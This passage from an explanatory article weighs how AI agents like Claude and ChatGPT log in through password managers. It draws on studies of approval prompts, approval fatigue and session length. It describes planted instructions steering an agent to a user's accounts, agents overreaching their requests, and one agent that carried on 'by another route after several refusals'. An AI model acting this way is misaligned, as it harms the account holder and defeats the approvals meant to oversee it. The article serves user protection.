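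With 1Password, she has to notice which account the window names, whether a lens order needs it, and whether the usual suggestion is missing.

To compare addresses, she has to spot one wrong letter in a name she may never have read closely, on a page built to fool her. Deciding whether a lens order needs her email account is easier because it depends on her own plans and takes no technical knowledge, but she still has to stop and ask herself. 1Password considers its responsibility to end at the decision to fill, and after that she is responsible for the item's security.

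### How well people read prompts

Research on older security warnings gives little reason for confidence. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reports that most quantitative studies found people dismiss security notifications more often than they should. One explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to a message the more often they see it. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cites brain scans that measured this effect, and evidence that people who learn to ignore warnings in one system may ignore similar ones in another. It also describes a study in which 53% of participants clicked through warnings on a banking site and entered their passwords.

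That banking study resembles the false lens shop case, except that its participants got a warning. ChatGPT's form shows the address, but if the review model has missed the fake, the customer gets no warning. According to *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers* (2018), users tend to ignore passive signs such as the browser's padlock, and warnings that interrupt them work better. The address in the form is a passive sign, whereas a password manager that won't fill the form interrupts the customer, who has to do something else to continue.

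Recent figures on agents' permission requests are no better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that changed one request in each session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

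Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk. The rate may well be higher among people protecting their own accounts, but it would have to be several times higher to make the prompts a dependable safeguard.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better prompt leads people to approve fewer unsafe requests. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person six safe and six unsafe requests in email, documents and purchasing. With a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's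 original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The last screen arranged the same facts around a statement of what the action would bring about, and people approved 24% of the unsafe requests.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from the final rearrangement could be due to chance, because the range of plausible effects included zero. But the median decision took 33 seconds with the final screen, compared with 16 with the conventional one, and approval of safe requests fell from 92% to 86%. Half the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary use, so people outside the study would probably be less alert.

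A login prompt gives the customer little information about the consequences of approving it. 1Password's window names the account and may show a reason, but the agent supplies that reason. A more useful window would show her own request beside the account: "You asked for contact lenses. Claude wants to open your email." To do this, the password manager would need a trustworthy copy of her request from the agent's maker.

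*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that referring more decisions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe, which suggests asking less often. But Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. She compared three permission systems in a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the request.

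One group was asked to approve every action. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group's block rate for excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then mostly said yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The day was short, so the study is better evidence of how people decide than of fatigue over months.

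In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control. Anthropic moved further towards the automatic reviewer on 22 October, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers. This shouldn't remove 1Password's prompt, which needs a fingerprint. Customers might read that prompt more carefully if they have fewer other requests to answer.

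None of these experiments tested login prompts. Logins come up less often than a programmer's commands, so the customer is unlikely to answer fifty in a sitting. But if habits carry over between systems, someone who has clicked through an agent's requests all morning may not treat the login as special. It is safer to assume that she will approve most of what she sees. In that case, the password-manager fill loses the least protection, because a careless approval still can't send the password to a false address.

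Refusing may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described an agent that continued by another route after several refusals. If Claude asks the customer for her email login during a lens order, she should stop the task as well as refuse, because Claude may otherwise look for another way into her email.

### More prompts or longer sessions

People who tire of prompts find ways to avoid them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user's settings had approved actions automatically. Some users accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. For logins, the equivalent is leaving the account signed in.

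The lens shop is a poor example here because the customer orders so rarely. Suppose the agent also uses her grocery account for twenty ten-minute tasks a month. If it signs out after each one, the account is open for 20 × 10 = 200 minutes, or about 3.3 hours. If one session lasts 30 days, the account is open for 30 × 24 = 720 hours, about 216 times as long. Signing out after each task requires 19 more logins and cuts the open time by about 717 hours, or nearly 38 hours per extra login.

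She can get most of this benefit with fewer prompts by grouping the tasks. If she runs them in four batches of five, she logs in four times and the account is open for only 3.3 hours.

Some open hours are more dangerous than others, but the sum counts them all equally. A planted instruction can do harm only while an agent is running, and the grocery tasks take 3.3 hours either way. The long session adds risk during the agent's other work. If the agent spends another 40 hours a month on email and research in the same browser, an instruction in any of that material could send it to the grocery account, which is then exposed to planted instructions for about 43 hours. The remaining 677 hours matter mainly if someone steals the cookie or breaks into the computer running the browser.

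Sites also set their own time limits, so some sessions end long before 720 hours. Few people would keep clearing a site's data from the cloud browser twenty times a month. OpenAI advised users of the older ChatGPT agent to clear the browser's data only after sensitive sessions.

The largest omission is the risk of the login itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one login in a thousand lands on a fake page and that she fails to notice half of the time. If she types her password 20 times a month, she makes 240 logins a year and can expect to lose the password 0.12 times a year, or about once in eight years. With one login a month, she can expect to lose it 0.006 times a year, or about once in 170 years. Shorter sessions therefore protect the account but require more logins, which make password theft more likely.

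A password manager removes most of that drawback, because the extra logins can't easily go to the wrong site and each takes only a fingerprint. So signing out after every task or batch of tasks makes sense for someone whose password manager fills in the login. For someone who types their passwords, it makes sense for a bank or email account, but a session of a few days may be the better compromise for a grocery shop.

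### The practical costs

Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds for a careful decision, so twenty approvals a month would take about 11 minutes. Typing a long password and a code on a phone could easily take longer. ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* notes that one task can cover several sites without a new prompt at each. That saves time, but the customer has to judge several logins at once. Agentic Mode may also lock her out of the extension while Claude works, whereas the cloud browser leaves her own browser free.

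Of the four designs, only an agent that holds the password can log in while the customer is asleep, and this convenience is the main reason people will keep using that design. If she has to type the password or approve the login, the agent can work unattended only in accounts that are already signed in. A nightly job therefore needs a long session, which counts against her in the calculation.

Each approach leaves out some accounts. A password manager can fill only a saved login, and neither ChatGPT's form nor 1Password for Claude has documented support for passkeys. Some sites that block the cloud browser will accept Claude's extension in the customer's own browser. Biometric Update's *AI agent security adoption helps push 1Password past $500M ARR* reported in November that some of the wider 1Password platform's connections to agents were available and others were still in development. 1Password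 warns that availability can also vary by region, device and sign-in method.

Lock-in differs between the two approaches. The sign-in form stores no passwords, so a customer who leaves ChatGPT only has to close some sessions. A vault stores all her passwords, but in its October announcement 1Password (2026) promised that one vault would serve agents from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. If that works, she can change agents without moving her passwords. She would still be limited to agents that 1Password supports, and someone who keeps her logins in Bitwarden would have to move them first. ChatGPT's own Password Manager creates the most lock-in, because the same company supplies the agent and keeps the logins.

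The worst case for a password manager is a breach of the vault itself, which could expose a hundred passwords where a fake page would get only one. Attackers also have a lot to gain, as 1Password says its enterprise vault protects more than 1.6 billion credentials and secrets. Encryption makes mass theft difficult, since someone who copied the stored vaults would still need each customer's account password and Secret Key. The November breach didn't reach the vaults.

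Much of this risk exists without agents. A customer who already keeps her passwords in 1Password faces this risk even if she types every login into ChatGPT's form, and connecting an agent to 1Password adds only the risk of that connection. Someone without a password manager avoids it, but she may well be reusing passwords instead.

Keeping the one-time codes for her accounts outside the vault would limit the loss, but 1Password couldn't then fill them in for the agent, so she would have to be there to type them.
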